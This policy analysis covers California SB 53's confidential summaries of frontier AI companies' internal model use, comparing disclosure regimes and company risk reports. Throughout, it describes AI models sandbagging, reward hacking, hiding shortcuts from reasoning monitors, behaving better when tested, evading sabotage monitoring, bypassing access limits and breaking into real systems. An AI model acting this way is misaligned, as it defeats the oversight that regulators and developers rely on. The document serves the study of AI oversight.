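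If Anthropic had filed on 31 March, the end of the first calendar quarter after SB 53 took effect, it could have told Cal OES about risks from the model's internal use a week before the public learned of the model. If a company with the same 91-day cycle had filed on 23 February, the day before internal use began, its next summary would have been due on 25 May, 48 days after the announcement. Both filing dates are hypothetical because real ones are not public.

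If internal use is equally likely to start at any point in the filing cycle, the chance that a filing date falls before the announcement is the length of the internal-only period divided by the interval between filings. For Mythos Preview, that is 42 divided by 91, or about 46%. The chance falls quickly when the period is shorter or the company files less often:

| Days between filings | 21 days of internal-only use | 42 days | 91 days |
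|---|---|---|---|
| 91 (quarterly) | 23% | 46% | 100% |
| 182 (twice a year) | 12% | 23% | 50% |
| 365 (yearly) | 6% | 12% | 25% |

These figures are a best case, because a filing date inside the period helps only if the company has already assessed the model and covers it in the summary. 31 March was the 35th day of Mythos Preview's internal use, so a company that finished its assessment in the sixth week would have had nothing on the model to send by then.

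Subdivision (d) does not require a company to file when it starts using a new model internally, even though (a)(4) provides for a review before that use becomes extensive. The act allows a company to adopt a schedule under which it also files after each such review, or to propose filing less often.

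## What would an informative summary contain?

SB 53 lets each company decide what its summary contains. The most detailed proposal for what to include is an April 2026 guide by Delaney and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They wrote it mainly for safety and evaluation teams at AI companies, and wanted a single format that would suit California, New York and the European Union.

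The guide borrows the *safety case* from safety engineering. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. The company has to state a conclusion and show how the evidence supports it, rather than just list its tests and leave readers to work out what they prove. Readers can then see which step to dispute.

### Two threats, three factors

Delaney and colleagues want separate arguments about two threats. One is a model that takes harmful actions on its own initiative. The other is an insider, meaning an employee or contractor who misuses a model, steals it or tampers with it. For each threat, the company should discuss three factors:

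- means: could the model or the insider cause serious harm, and do it covertly?
- motive: is the model or the insider inclined to?
- opportunity: would the company's access rules, monitoring and other safeguards leave a chance to do it undetected?

The harm can occur only if the model has the means, motive and opportunity, so in principle a company could argue only that one of them is absent. The guide advises against this because any one of those arguments can fail. A model that lacks the means today may have them after the next round of training. Controls can break in ways nobody foresaw, so an argument from lack of opportunity is strongest when the company regularly tests its controls by attacking them. Delaney and colleagues expect motive to matter most in the long run, since a very capable model with wide access will have both the means and the opportunity.

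The guide leaves out accidents, such as a model writing faulty code because the task was too hard for it, but SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk has no general exception for them. An unsupervised model that attacked the wrong network during a security exercise might cause the kind of incident the act lists, so a company using the guide in California should probably add a passage on accidents.

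### Evidence about the model

To assess a model's means, the guide starts with scores on difficult public benchmarks, but an official would learn more from the company's own measurements. These include the share of engineering tasks in the company's real codebase that the model can complete, the computing power used for AI-designed experiments, and spending on AI research models relative to researchers' salaries. These figures also show how far the company has automated its research, which it might otherwise have no duty to report.

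A low score is reassuring only if the model performed as well as it could. Models can *sandbag*, or deliberately underperform to hide what they can do, so Delaney and colleagues also ask whether the model can tell a test from real work and whether people can follow its reasoning. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and monitors can read it. If training penalises what the model writes there, the model may learn to write more acceptable reasoning while behaving as before, and an official could not detect this from a benchmark score. Anthropic accidentally trained against its models' written reasoning at least twice, according to the guide. The incidents affected Claude Mythos Preview and two other models, and Anthropic was unsure how much Mythos Preview's reasoning had changed as a result.

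Evidence on motive comes partly from "honeypot" tests, in which a model seems to have a chance to act against its developer unobserved. It also comes from cases of *reward hacking*, where a model scores well without doing the task, for example by writing code that passes its tests but doesn't work. Companies should also report odd behaviour in ordinary use, and the guide sets a low threshold so that warning signs reach the reader before anyone has confirmed what they mean. If another company's model has misbehaved badly, the report should explain why the same thing is unlikely here. A known weakness of all this evidence is that models sometimes behave well because they think someone is testing them.

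On opportunity, the company should describe what staff use the model for, especially whether it helps make decisions such as approving a training run or a release. It should report how much of the code the model writes goes into use without human review, what share of known bad behaviour its monitoring catches, and how often the monitoring raises false alarms. The most direct evidence comes from tests in which a model tries to defeat the controls. Some companies train a model to attempt sabotage and check whether their monitoring detects it.

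### Evidence about people

An insider's means depend on how much the internal model adds to what anyone can already get. Companies can measure this with controlled experiments comparing people who use the model with people who have only public tools. These studies are slow, so the guide calls for them only after a significant advance in capabilities. The guide also covers whether the model refuses plainly harmful requests from authorised staff.

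To address motive, the company would summarise how it vets people for sensitive jobs, any violations of its security rules, and how many people it has flagged as a concern, as far as privacy and employment law allow. To address opportunity, it would give the approximate number of people with each level of access, including access to model versions with reduced safety filters, and describe how it monitors these people.

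Delaney and colleagues acknowledge that the guide goes furthest beyond current industry practice here. They also quote Anthropic's admission in February 2026 that it did not yet have the security needed to defend against sophisticated insiders. An official would learn more from an admission like this than from a long list of precautions.

Because details of these defences could help a malicious employee, the guide puts them in a separate confidential annex. In California the whole summary is already confidential, so an annex wouldn't change what the public sees. But it would let Cal OES show these details to fewer officials and let the company show them to fewer staff.

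### When to send an update

Delaney and colleagues set out three questions for deciding when to report.

Under the guide, the company first asks whether an internal system poses a higher risk than any it has released. The system might be more capable, have fewer safeguards, or have been through a new kind of training that makes misbehaviour harder to rule out, such as training that leads it to reason in numbers instead of words. A new tool or changed instructions don't count by themselves. If the system is no riskier than the company's public ones, the guide requires nothing beyond what the law requires.

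If the system is riskier, the company checks whether its last safety case still holds. The safety case no longer holds if any of the three factors has worsened or if a serious incident has surprised the company. The company then has 14 days to send an update, which can cover only the affected factors if the rest of the argument still holds. A company with no safety case yet has to write a full one.

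If the old argument does hold, the company sends another report once three months have passed since the last one. The new report may closely resemble the previous one, but regular reporting catches the case where many small changes add up to a large one.

Under the 14-day rule, counting from the first day of internal use, an update on Mythos Preview would have been due by 10 March 2026, four weeks before Anthropic announced the model. A quarterly filing might have missed that period. Anthropic could perhaps have reported something even sooner, since Delaney and colleagues note that it carried out a 24-hour review before internal use began.

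### Making the argument open to challenge

A company could supply all this evidence and still write a one-sided report, so the guide also recommends including the strongest counterarguments to the report's conclusion, as is common in nuclear and aviation safety. The report should also state what the company is unsure of and, where possible, how large the uncertainty is.

The summary should also explain why any evidence is missing. Otherwise the reader can't tell whether the company left out a test because it was irrelevant, because nobody ran it, or because the result was bad. According to Delaney and colleagues, METR did this well in its evaluation of GPT-5 when it stated that the model's limited abilities made certain sabotage tests unnecessary. A technical annex would describe the tests in enough detail for others to repeat them.

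### Where the guide and SB 53 part ways

Delaney and colleagues present their recommendations as a "gold standard" that exceeds the legal minimum in several respects. Most of the recommendations exceed what California requires. SB 53 does not require a safety case, counterarguments, reasons for omissions, a technical annex or an update within 14 days, and it specifies none of the evidence on means, motive and opportunity. The guide says at one point that developers must produce reports "describing their safeguards and residual risks", which goes further than the act's wording supports.

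In a few places, though, a company that followed the guide too literally could fall short of the act. SB 53 defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, so a company may have to submit a summary about a model that is no riskier than its public ones. A footnote in the guide recommends at least a brief report in that case. Delaney and colleagues also consider it enough to report on the riskiest of several similar models and explain why the argument extends to the rest. But if the company has assessed the others separately, the act's words "any assessment" seem to cover those assessments too.

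The standard of acceptable risk is a harder problem. The guide's test is whether internal use adds meaningfully to the risk from AI systems and other tools that are already public. SB 53's exclusion for publicly available information is narrower, because another general-purpose AI model doesn't count as a source. If an internal model gives the same help with a weapon as a rival's public chatbot, the added risk may be small by the guide's measure, but the act's exclusion does not apply. A company would therefore have to consider the total risk as well as the added risk.

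### New York and Illinois

Two other states have adopted the same duty in almost the same words, and neither has added a list of what the summaries must contain. Both laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

Under New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the summaries go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. A company that wants a schedule other than quarterly needs the office's agreement, whereas in California it need only notify Cal OES. New York also requires companies' public frameworks to describe "in detail" how they handle internal use, and a more detailed commitment to assess the risks of that use should give a company more to summarise.

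The biggest difference is that the New York office can make rules, and may consider additional reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency. SB 53 gives Cal OES express power to make rules only about federal substitutes for incident reporting. The New York office could therefore write a list of contents, perhaps based on the guide. If it did, companies might well send the same document to California to save work.

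Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the summaries go to the state's emergency management agency. The Act's sentence on timing ends with "agreed upon by the Agency", which could apply to an alternative schedule or only to written updates.

Unlike California, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to examine their compliance with the section of its act that contains the summary duty. The act takes effect in 2027 and the audit requirement starts in 2028, as the law firm Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains. The auditor can see all the material reasonably necessary for the job, so it could compare a summary with the assessment behind it. That should make it harder to file no summary or a false one. It would do less about an accurate summary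 with little detail, because the auditor would have no required contents to check it against.

### The European Union's Model Report

The EU is much more specific about contents. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives developers a way to comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that decline to sign it must show by other means that they meet the same obligations, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026).

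A company that signs must send the EU's AI Office a *Model Report*. Delaney and colleagues quote three requirements that bear on internal use. The company must describe how it has used the model and expects to use it, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. It must justify in detail why it considers the risks acceptable, and it must describe all its security measures. The company must also count a model's ability to automate AI research among the sources of risk, which SB 53 does not require.

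The Model Report is less useful as an early warning, because it is tied to release. BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a law firm's guide, says that companies must provide it before they place a model on the market. Under the Code, companies are also expected to run lighter evaluations throughout a model's life, at trigger points they choose. But a company that never puts a model on the market never reaches the point at which a Model Report is usually due.

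It is also unclear whether the AI Act covers such a model. Pistillo (2026) calls this an open question and examines the arguments on both sides in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*. The Act applies to companies that put AI systems "into service", and a company arguably does this when it starts using a system in-house. The Act can also apply when people in the EU use a system's output, so it might apply if an internal model in California wrote software for a European product.

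However, the Act exempts AI developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development, as well as research, testing and development that take place before a model is on the market or in service. Whether these exemptions cover internal use depends largely on whether building the next commercial model counts as science, and whether months of daily use still count as development. A model that also helps the legal or personnel department, to use two of Pistillo's examples, would be hard to describe as "solely" for scientific research. A model reserved for AI research would have a stronger claim to the exemption, although many people worry most about that use.

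The Code refers to models that companies are "using", but it can't settle whether the exemptions apply, because it is only a means of complying with the Act. If they do apply, California will be entitled to information about some unreleased models that companies don't have to tell the EU about. For models on the EU market, a company that has signed the Code will already have written much of what an informative Californian summary needs.

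### One invented model, two summaries

The following example is invented, including the company, the model and every number. A company called Fennick trains a model called Larch and starts using it internally on 12 April 2027. At the end of June it sends Cal OES this summary:

> During the quarter, Fennick assessed catastrophic risk from internal use of its frontier models, including risks from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Fennick concluded that the risk is low with current safeguards.

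This arguably meets the statute, because it summarises an assessment, covers the main subjects and gives the result. If the assessment had turned up some worrying incidents, Fennick might have treated the risk they pointed to as immaterial and left it out. In Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, the lawyer Michael Borgia says that New York's definition of catastrophic risk lets companies do this where the judgement is plausible. Both that definition and SB 53's use the words "foreseeable and material".

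Here is a summary of the same quarter that follows the guide, without its annexes:

> Fennick has used Larch internally since 12 April 2027. Larch is more capable than any model the company has released. Staff use it to write code and run training experiments, and about 15% of its code goes into use without human review. Larch has no part in decisions to train or release models. Fennick's previous safety case relied on its models being unable to complete projects that take several days. Larch can complete them, so Fennick sent Cal OES a new safety case on 23 April. Larch completes 62% of a sample of Fennick's own engineering tasks, against 41% for the best released model. Fennick assumes that Larch could sabotage research if it tried. In 400 tests where Larch seemed to be unobserved, it took a forbidden action twice. In ordinary use it got around a limit on its access three times, apparently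 to finish its work. Staff investigated and found no damage. Fennick also trained a copy of Larch to attempt sabotage, and monitoring caught 46 of its 50 attempts. Fennick has fixed the weakness behind two of the four misses and is working on the others. Fennick judges the risk of a catastrophe to be low, because Larch rarely misbehaves and monitoring catches most attempts. The strongest objection is that Larch may behave better when it recognises a test. It mentioned that it might be in a test in 30% of the 400 tests, so its true rate of misbehaviour may be higher. Fennick cannot give a reliable probability of catastrophe. It did not repeat its study of biological weapons, because Larch scored no higher than the released model on screening tests. A separate annex covers insiders.

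A reader at Cal OES could answer very different questions from the two:

| Question | Three-sentence summary | Summary that follows the guide |
|---|---|---|
| Did the company assess catastrophic risk? | Yes | Yes |
| Is it using a model more capable than any it has released? | Can't tell | Yes, since 12 April |
| What does the model do there? | Can't tell | Writes code and runs experiments |
| Has anything important changed since last quarter? | Can't tell | Yes, the old safety case no longer holds |
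| Has the model got around any controls? | Can't tell | Yes, three times in ordinary use |
| How well does monitoring work? | Can't tell | It caught 46 of 50 attempts in a test |
| How many people can use a version with reduced safety filters? | Can't tell | The annex should give a number |
| Is the company right that the risk is low? | Can't tell | Can't tell, but the main objection is clear |

The longer summary also lets the official estimate how likely sabotage is to get past monitoring. If monitoring catches 92% of sabotage attempts and each attempt is independent, there is a 57% chance that at least one of ten would get through (1 − 0.92^10). Monitoring would almost certainly catch others, so Fennick would know it had a problem. The official could then ask what Fennick does after it catches an attempt, which the summary doesn't cover.

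Fennick wrote both documents and is the official's only source for the numbers in them. But the longer one contains specific claims that an employee, or an auditor in Illinois, could show to be wrong.

### The case for brevity

One respectable reason to send the state less than the guide proposes is to save staff time. The longer specimen is only about 300 words, but the tests behind it might occupy a team for weeks, and the people who can run them are often the ones who would otherwise be making the model safer. To limit this work, Delaney and colleagues let companies refer to recent results instead of repeating a study, and let a routine quarterly report largely reaffirm the previous one. The EU's Code similarly calls for detail in proportion to the risk.

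Security is a stronger reason, because anyone who stole the longer summary would learn that Fennick's monitoring has two unfixed weaknesses, though not what they are. The guide also warns that a misbehaving AI system might get access to what its developer has reported about it. Fennick can reduce both risks by giving the number and seriousness of the weaknesses but leaving out the methods. The technical annex is harder to defend on security grounds, since it would contain the prompts and scoring rules for the tests, and a model that had seen them might recognise the tests more easily.

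Numbers can also seem more reliable than they are. Monitoring caught 46 of 50 attempts, but with so few trials, a standard 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 81% to 98%. That range applies only if real sabotage would resemble the attempts Fennick devised. An official who wrote "92% effective" in a briefing note would mislead its readers. Delaney and colleagues think false precision is worse than admitted uncertainty. That is a reason to explain what a number means, and sometimes to leave it out.

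The guide acknowledges that reporting is only as valuable as the regulator's ability to assess it. The experts who led the drafting of the EU Code's safety chapter wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. An emergency agency with a few people working on the subject might learn more from one clear page than from fifty pages of benchmark results.

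A compulsory list of contents could also go out of date. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a think tank's comparison of the three state laws, supports mandatory transparency partly because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can. That is a good argument against writing particular benchmarks into law, but a weaker one against asking a company what has changed, what went wrong and what the best objection is to its conclusion, since those questions should still make sense when the benchmarks are obsolete.

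All these arguments favour a short summary, but none of them favours an empty one. Fennick could have kept to three sentences and still told Cal OES most of what matters:

> Since 12 April, staff have used a model more capable than any Fennick has released. The model has invalidated the company's previous safety case. It got around a limit on its access three times in ordinary use, and monitoring missed four of 50 sabotage attempts in a test. Fennick judges the risk of catastrophe to be low, but the model may behave better when it recognises a test.

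## What could the state learn that the public cannot?

What the state could learn depends heavily on the company. Anthropic publishes long reports on the risks of its internal models, so a short confidential summary might give Cal OES little that a patient member of the public couldn't find, though the summary could arrive sooner. If a company publishes almost nothing about its internal use of its models, the state would learn something new from even one candid page.

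### What Anthropic tells everyone

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August with some passages redacted, is probably the fullest public account of an unreleased model. In it, Anthropic disclosed that it had trained two successors to Claude Mythos 5, which it called Model 1 and Model 2. Staff were using Model 2, the more capable one, to write software and automate engineering work, according to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026).

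Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2, although staff used it "heavily". The company told Axios that it routinely trains many exploratory models it doesn't intend to release. Anthropic could have kept quiet about this one, so describing it added to the public record.

The August report also comes close to being a safety case. Anthropic bases its argument about misalignment on eight main claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that the expected harm from misalignment it already knows about is low. The report describes the review Anthropic conducts before using a model internally. An appendix covers how the company monitors internal use, reviews code changes, confines models to closed test environments and protects their weights. Delaney and colleagues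 write that many recommendations in their guide reflect what Anthropic and other leading developers had already published in such reports.

Some of the contents were unflattering. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed that filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon had not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 until April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* called the filter gap the most serious thing in the document, and noted that most coverage had led with the misalignment estimate.

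If those contractors were helping to develop or evaluate the models, SB 53 would not count their access as deployment, and the gap might well belong in an internal-use summary. If Anthropic had assessed the gap by the end of June and filed a summary then, Cal OES could have known about it 45 days before the public did.

Two earlier documents cover similar topics. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic described how it monitored internal use of its programming tool, Claude Code. It redacted one appendix entirely, including its title in the table of contents. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview, published in April, has sections on the model's ability to keep secrets and to reason in ways that people can't read. Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview seemed to be the best-aligned model it had released, but that it could sometimes take concerning actions. The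 dangers Anthropic examined include the model copying itself out of the company and a rogue copy running persistently inside it.

Anthropic published the update on the day it announced the model. The public got a lot of detail, but only after the period of purely internal use had ended.

In a report on the risk of sabotage by an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic said it had removed text that would directly increase the risk of misuse or reveal commercially sensitive information without enough benefit to the public. Its technical staff and an internal team responsible for challenging the report could read the full version, and it planned to show the redacted text to some external reviewers. METR received an unredacted copy (METR, 2026). It is unclear whether Cal OES did. SB 53 requires only a summary, but it doesn't prohibit a company from attaching the whole report.

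### OpenAI, Google and the quieter companies

OpenAI has published figures on its internal use that officials would probably like to have from every company. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published on 18 November 2026, OpenAI estimated that when its agents were given research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, they completed 46% without help in October, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing code that serves models. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices.

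These numbers show how much OpenAI's research has come to depend on its agents, but not which systems the agents can reach or how often they get around their controls. Under SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, those questions matter more for a summary than the agents' productivity does.

Google disclosed a training accident in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, published in October. A penalty for taking shortcuts had mistakenly been applied to the model's written reasoning. The model then discussed its shortcuts openly 61% less often, and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Outsiders could hardly have discovered this. Officials need facts like this to judge a company that relies on reading its models' reasoning to catch misbehaviour. Google chose to publish the accident, but another company could keep a similar one to itself.

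Comparable accounts from xAI or Meta are hard to find. xAI has dropped the sentence in its framework about how it assessed internal use. The state could learn the most from summaries by companies like these. But a company that publishes little may also have assessed little, and SB 53 would let it send Cal OES a summary no more detailed than its public statements.

In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper identify three weaknesses in how American and European rules handled internal use in 2025. The rules were often unclear about whether they covered internal systems. They tended to check compliance at a single moment, although internal systems keep changing. Companies also knew far more about those systems than regulators did.

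California's summaries deal fairly well with the first problem, since SB 53 names internal use, and repeated filing helps with the second. They do much less about the third, because the company that has the information also decides how much of it to write down.

### How much the redactions hide

METR has seen more of Anthropic's internal evidence than the public has, and its findings give some idea of what redaction removes. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a consultant's article about the project, reports that Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training metrics and time with its researchers between 12 August and 29 October. METR neither requested nor received access to the models themselves. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from what METR published, but METR could tell readers when a finding depended on information they couldn't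 see.

The result was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR also disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic told METR that it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster.

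The redactions deprived readers of only limited information about the size of the speed-up. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. After October 2025 the scores rose at about 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the assumed difficulty of the tasks. METR also saw redacted evidence, but still wrote that a true figure of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it. That evidence may have made METR more confident that the speed-up was real, but METR remained unsure how large it was.

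The redactions removed much more of the evidence about the cause. METR subjectively estimated that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the increase by October 2026. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that METR's reasons for thinking AI was mainly responsible were redacted. She works at METR but took no part in the project and has not read the unredacted report. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the analysis of what might slow the acceleration is also missing.

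A government would have good reason to want those parts. One Anthropic researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor in the speed-up, in which case progress should slow when hiring does. But if models are speeding up the work of building better models, each improvement could bring the next one sooner. METR judged AI to be the larger cause, but the public can't examine most of the grounds for that judgement. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

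Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, accepted that the redactions made it harder for outsiders to verify METR's work. Brinsa reports that he defended the redactions, saying that the missing details were commercially valuable and might help competitors speed up. That concern is serious because faster competitors could make the risks worse as well as cost Anthropic money.

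Some information about unreleased models did become public. Mowshowitz writes that, with public models alone, one could argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos Preview, and otherwise continued at its old pace. Adding the newer internal models made this argument much harder to defend and raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

METR also read the private version of the August risk report, and Brinsa quotes both versions. In the public version, Anthropic reported a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic was less sure. Its central estimate was just below two, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would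 have been more informative than "less than two".

The difference matters because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets a threshold that is met when the pace of progress doubles and AI is plausibly the cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its models as of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. In early November, Anthropic wrote in a filing for investors that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, the company said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

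Anthropic's public sentence in August matched its central estimate, so it wasn't false, but it left out the company's doubt about that estimate. The doubt doesn't seem to have been much of a secret, since the private wording has been public since November. Summaries tend to leave out such doubts, and an employee condensing the private report for Cal OES could easily have written only "not yet by a factor of 2".

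Anthropic has been more open about other risks. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) drew on the internal version of the same August report. Anthropic could have redacted the review or vetoed its publication, but did neither. The review was much lighter and relied only on the report, so the reviewers had fewer secrets to reveal. Still, the contrast suggests that Anthropic guards evidence about the speed of its research more closely than evidence about whether its models might misbehave.

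SB 53 does little to fill that gap, because the act does not treat faster research as a catastrophic risk in itself. The state is therefore entitled to very little information on the subject where Anthropic redacted the most. Anthropic could send the evidence voluntarily. Its worry about helping other developers applies much less to a confidential file at an emergency agency, unless the file is stolen.

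### The two records compared

The table compares what companies have made public with what an internal-use summary could contain. "Required" means SB 53 obliges a company to include the information, and "possible" means the company may choose to include it. No summary appears to be public, so it is not known whether any of this information has been filed.

| Information | What the public has | What a summary could add | Status under SB 53 |
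|---|---|---|---|
| The outcome of an assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Detailed arguments from Anthropic, less from others | The outcome for companies that publish little | Required in summary form, if the company made an assessment |
| That an unreleased model exists | Anthropic has described Model 2 | Models that no company has announced | Possible |
| When internal use began | 24 February 2026 for Mythos Preview, disclosed afterwards | The date, while the model is still only in-house | Possible |
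| What the model may access | General accounts of monitoring and containment | Particular systems, permissions and weak points | Possible |
| Versions with fewer safeguards | Some examples from Anthropic | Who can use them, and for what | Possible |
| Results that stopped or delayed a release | Announced for some models | Results for models the public has never heard of | Possible, and required in summary form if they are part of the assessment |
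| Changes between quarters | Occasional reports, months apart | What has changed since the last filing | Possible |

The first row is the only one that SB 53 clearly requires. A company could write about "our frontier models" in general without revealing that one of them is unreleased.

The public probably knows least about what AI companies' models can access internally. In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during tests. Greg Casar, a member of the US Congress, then asked the company for more information. A follow-up letter from his office listed questions that Anthropic had not fully answered, including which of its internal systems a compromised model could reach and what the company had disclosed to any government body. If Anthropic has described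 its models' permissions in a summary, Cal OES already knows more about their access than Casar did.

The public knows somewhat more about versions with fewer safeguards, at least at Anthropic. Delaney and colleagues cite the Mythos Preview system card, in which the company disclosed using a helpful-only version in a virology experiment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) confirms that the models in the July incidents were also deliberately run without cyber safeguards. The state could learn from a regular summary how many people can use such versions and whether that number is growing.

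Cal OES might be the only outsider to learn why a company canceled a model that nobody outside the company knew about. Companies sometimes announce results that delay a release. Axios reported in August that OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because it couldn't rule out critical cyber capabilities. But a company has a reason to explain a delay when customers are waiting for the model, and it can cancel a model that outsiders don't know about without explaining anything.

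The state could also see patterns that no single company's report would show, because it receives summaries from all the companies covered. Anthropic began reviewing its past security tests only after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic found its three incidents among 141,006 runs. If two companies had privately reported similar weaknesses in how they contained their models, an attentive official could have seen the pattern before either company published anything. But both companies would have had to notice the weakness and include it in their summaries.

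### When the public report is better

A summary can include only what the company knows. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes this as the first assessment of its kind at a frontier AI company. If Anthropic had sent Cal OES a completely frank account of its monitoring in February, that account could not have mentioned those vulnerabilities.

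A summary can also make weak evidence look stronger than it is. In its February risk report, Anthropic relied partly on a staff survey to judge how much AI was accelerating its research. METR (2026) found that this part of the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, it criticised the survey's sample size and how Anthropic had framed it, and thought the results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. In a summary, the survey might appear only as "internal evidence", and an official would have no way to tell that it was weak.

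Redactions therefore don't reliably show how much is missing. METR found no specific redactions in that section that Anthropic had asked it to comment on. Yet Anthropic had relied substantially on evidence that it summarised but did not publish, including the full survey results and its internal monitoring for signs of acceleration. Every internal-use summary also condenses its evidence, and SB 53 doesn't give Cal OES the access that METR had to some of the underlying evidence.

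Cal OES could therefore receive less information about Anthropic's internal models than anyone can download. The company could legally have sent the state three sentences in the month it published 186 pages. An official who wanted to understand Model 2 would do better to start with the public report, then check the summary for anything newer or anything Anthropic had blacked out of the report.

The public version also has more readers. The Next Web pointed out the contractor gap when most coverage was about something else. A small office reading a confidential document might have found the gap too, but if the office had missed it, no outside reader would have caught it.

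Published reports still depend on trust. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, welcomed the August report because Anthropic had revealed more than it had to, some of it alarming, but he assumed that the company was not "silently omitting the worst of it". Cal OES has to assume the same about the summaries, although SB 53's ban on misleading statements gives that assumption some legal support.

Independent evaluators working inside the companies could test that assumption. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to giving them access similar to employees'. Charnock and colleagues recommend that the evaluators work there continuously and publish detailed reports at least every quarter, from which the company could redact only sensitive information. If the companies also agreed to this, the public would get an independent account of internal use about as often as Cal OES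 gets the companies' own summaries.

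## Who inside the state can read them?

SB 53 requires Cal OES to limit access to the internal-use summaries to people who need to know what is in them, but does not identify those people. A separate law almost certainly lets the State Auditor read the summaries. The Attorney General also has a good claim to access. For most other officials, access depends on why the act's sharing clause omits the summaries.

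### A rule without names

Section 22757.13(b)(2) requires Cal OES to take "all necessary precautions" to limit access to "only personnel with a specific need to know the information", and to protect the files from unauthorised access. The Legislature did not specify which posts qualify, how to judge need or who decides. The act also does not expressly require Cal OES to write down its criteria or log who opens a file, though an agency taking all necessary precautions would presumably do both.

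The word "specific" suggests that seniority or general interest isn't enough. An analyst who compares a company's latest filing with its previous one needs to read both. The director of Cal OES might not need to read either unless the analyst found something alarming.

The act is less clear about whose personnel it means. The duty falls on Cal OES, so the most natural reading is its own staff. But the Legislature did not write "personnel of the office," so the term could also cover someone at another agency who needs the information for a particular task.

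Besides the summaries, the rule protects "any reports related to internal use", which would include a report of a critical safety incident that happened while a company was using a model internally.

### The missing item in the sharing clause

Subdivision (e) of the same section lets the Attorney General and Cal OES send reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or "appropriate state agencies". It covers reports of critical safety incidents and employees' whistleblower reports under the act. Before sending a report, they must "strongly consider" any risks to trade secrets, public safety, a developer's cybersecurity or national security. Subdivision (e) does not mention internal-use summaries, although the next subdivision lists all three kinds of document.

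| | Incident reports | Whistleblower reports | Internal-use summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exempt from the Public Records Act | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Express permission to share with other parts of government | Yes | Yes | No |
| Need-to-know rule at Cal OES | If related to internal use | If related to internal use | Yes |
| Anonymised annual report from 2027 | Yes, from Cal OES | Yes, from the Attorney General | No |

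On a strict reading, the omission bars Cal OES from sharing the summaries with anyone outside the agency. When a legislature lists some things and leaves out a similar one, courts often infer that the omission was deliberate. The inference is stronger here because the next subdivision does mention the summaries. The strict reading also avoids an odd result, in which Cal OES would have to weigh trade secrets and national security before forwarding an incident report but not before forwarding a summary that might describe an unreleased model.

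On a permissive reading, subdivision (e) allows two kinds of report to be shared and forbids nothing, so the need-to-know rule and general law would determine who may see a summary. The act's instruction that it "shall be liberally construed to effectuate its purposes" supports this reading, since one of those purposes is to give the government timely and accurate information. The rules for incident reports about internal use also support it. Cal OES must restrict those reports to people with a need to know, yet it may send them to the Legislature, which suggests that people outside the agency can have such a need. A defender of the strict reading could reply that subdivision (e) is an exception to the need-to-know rule and doesn't cover the summaries.

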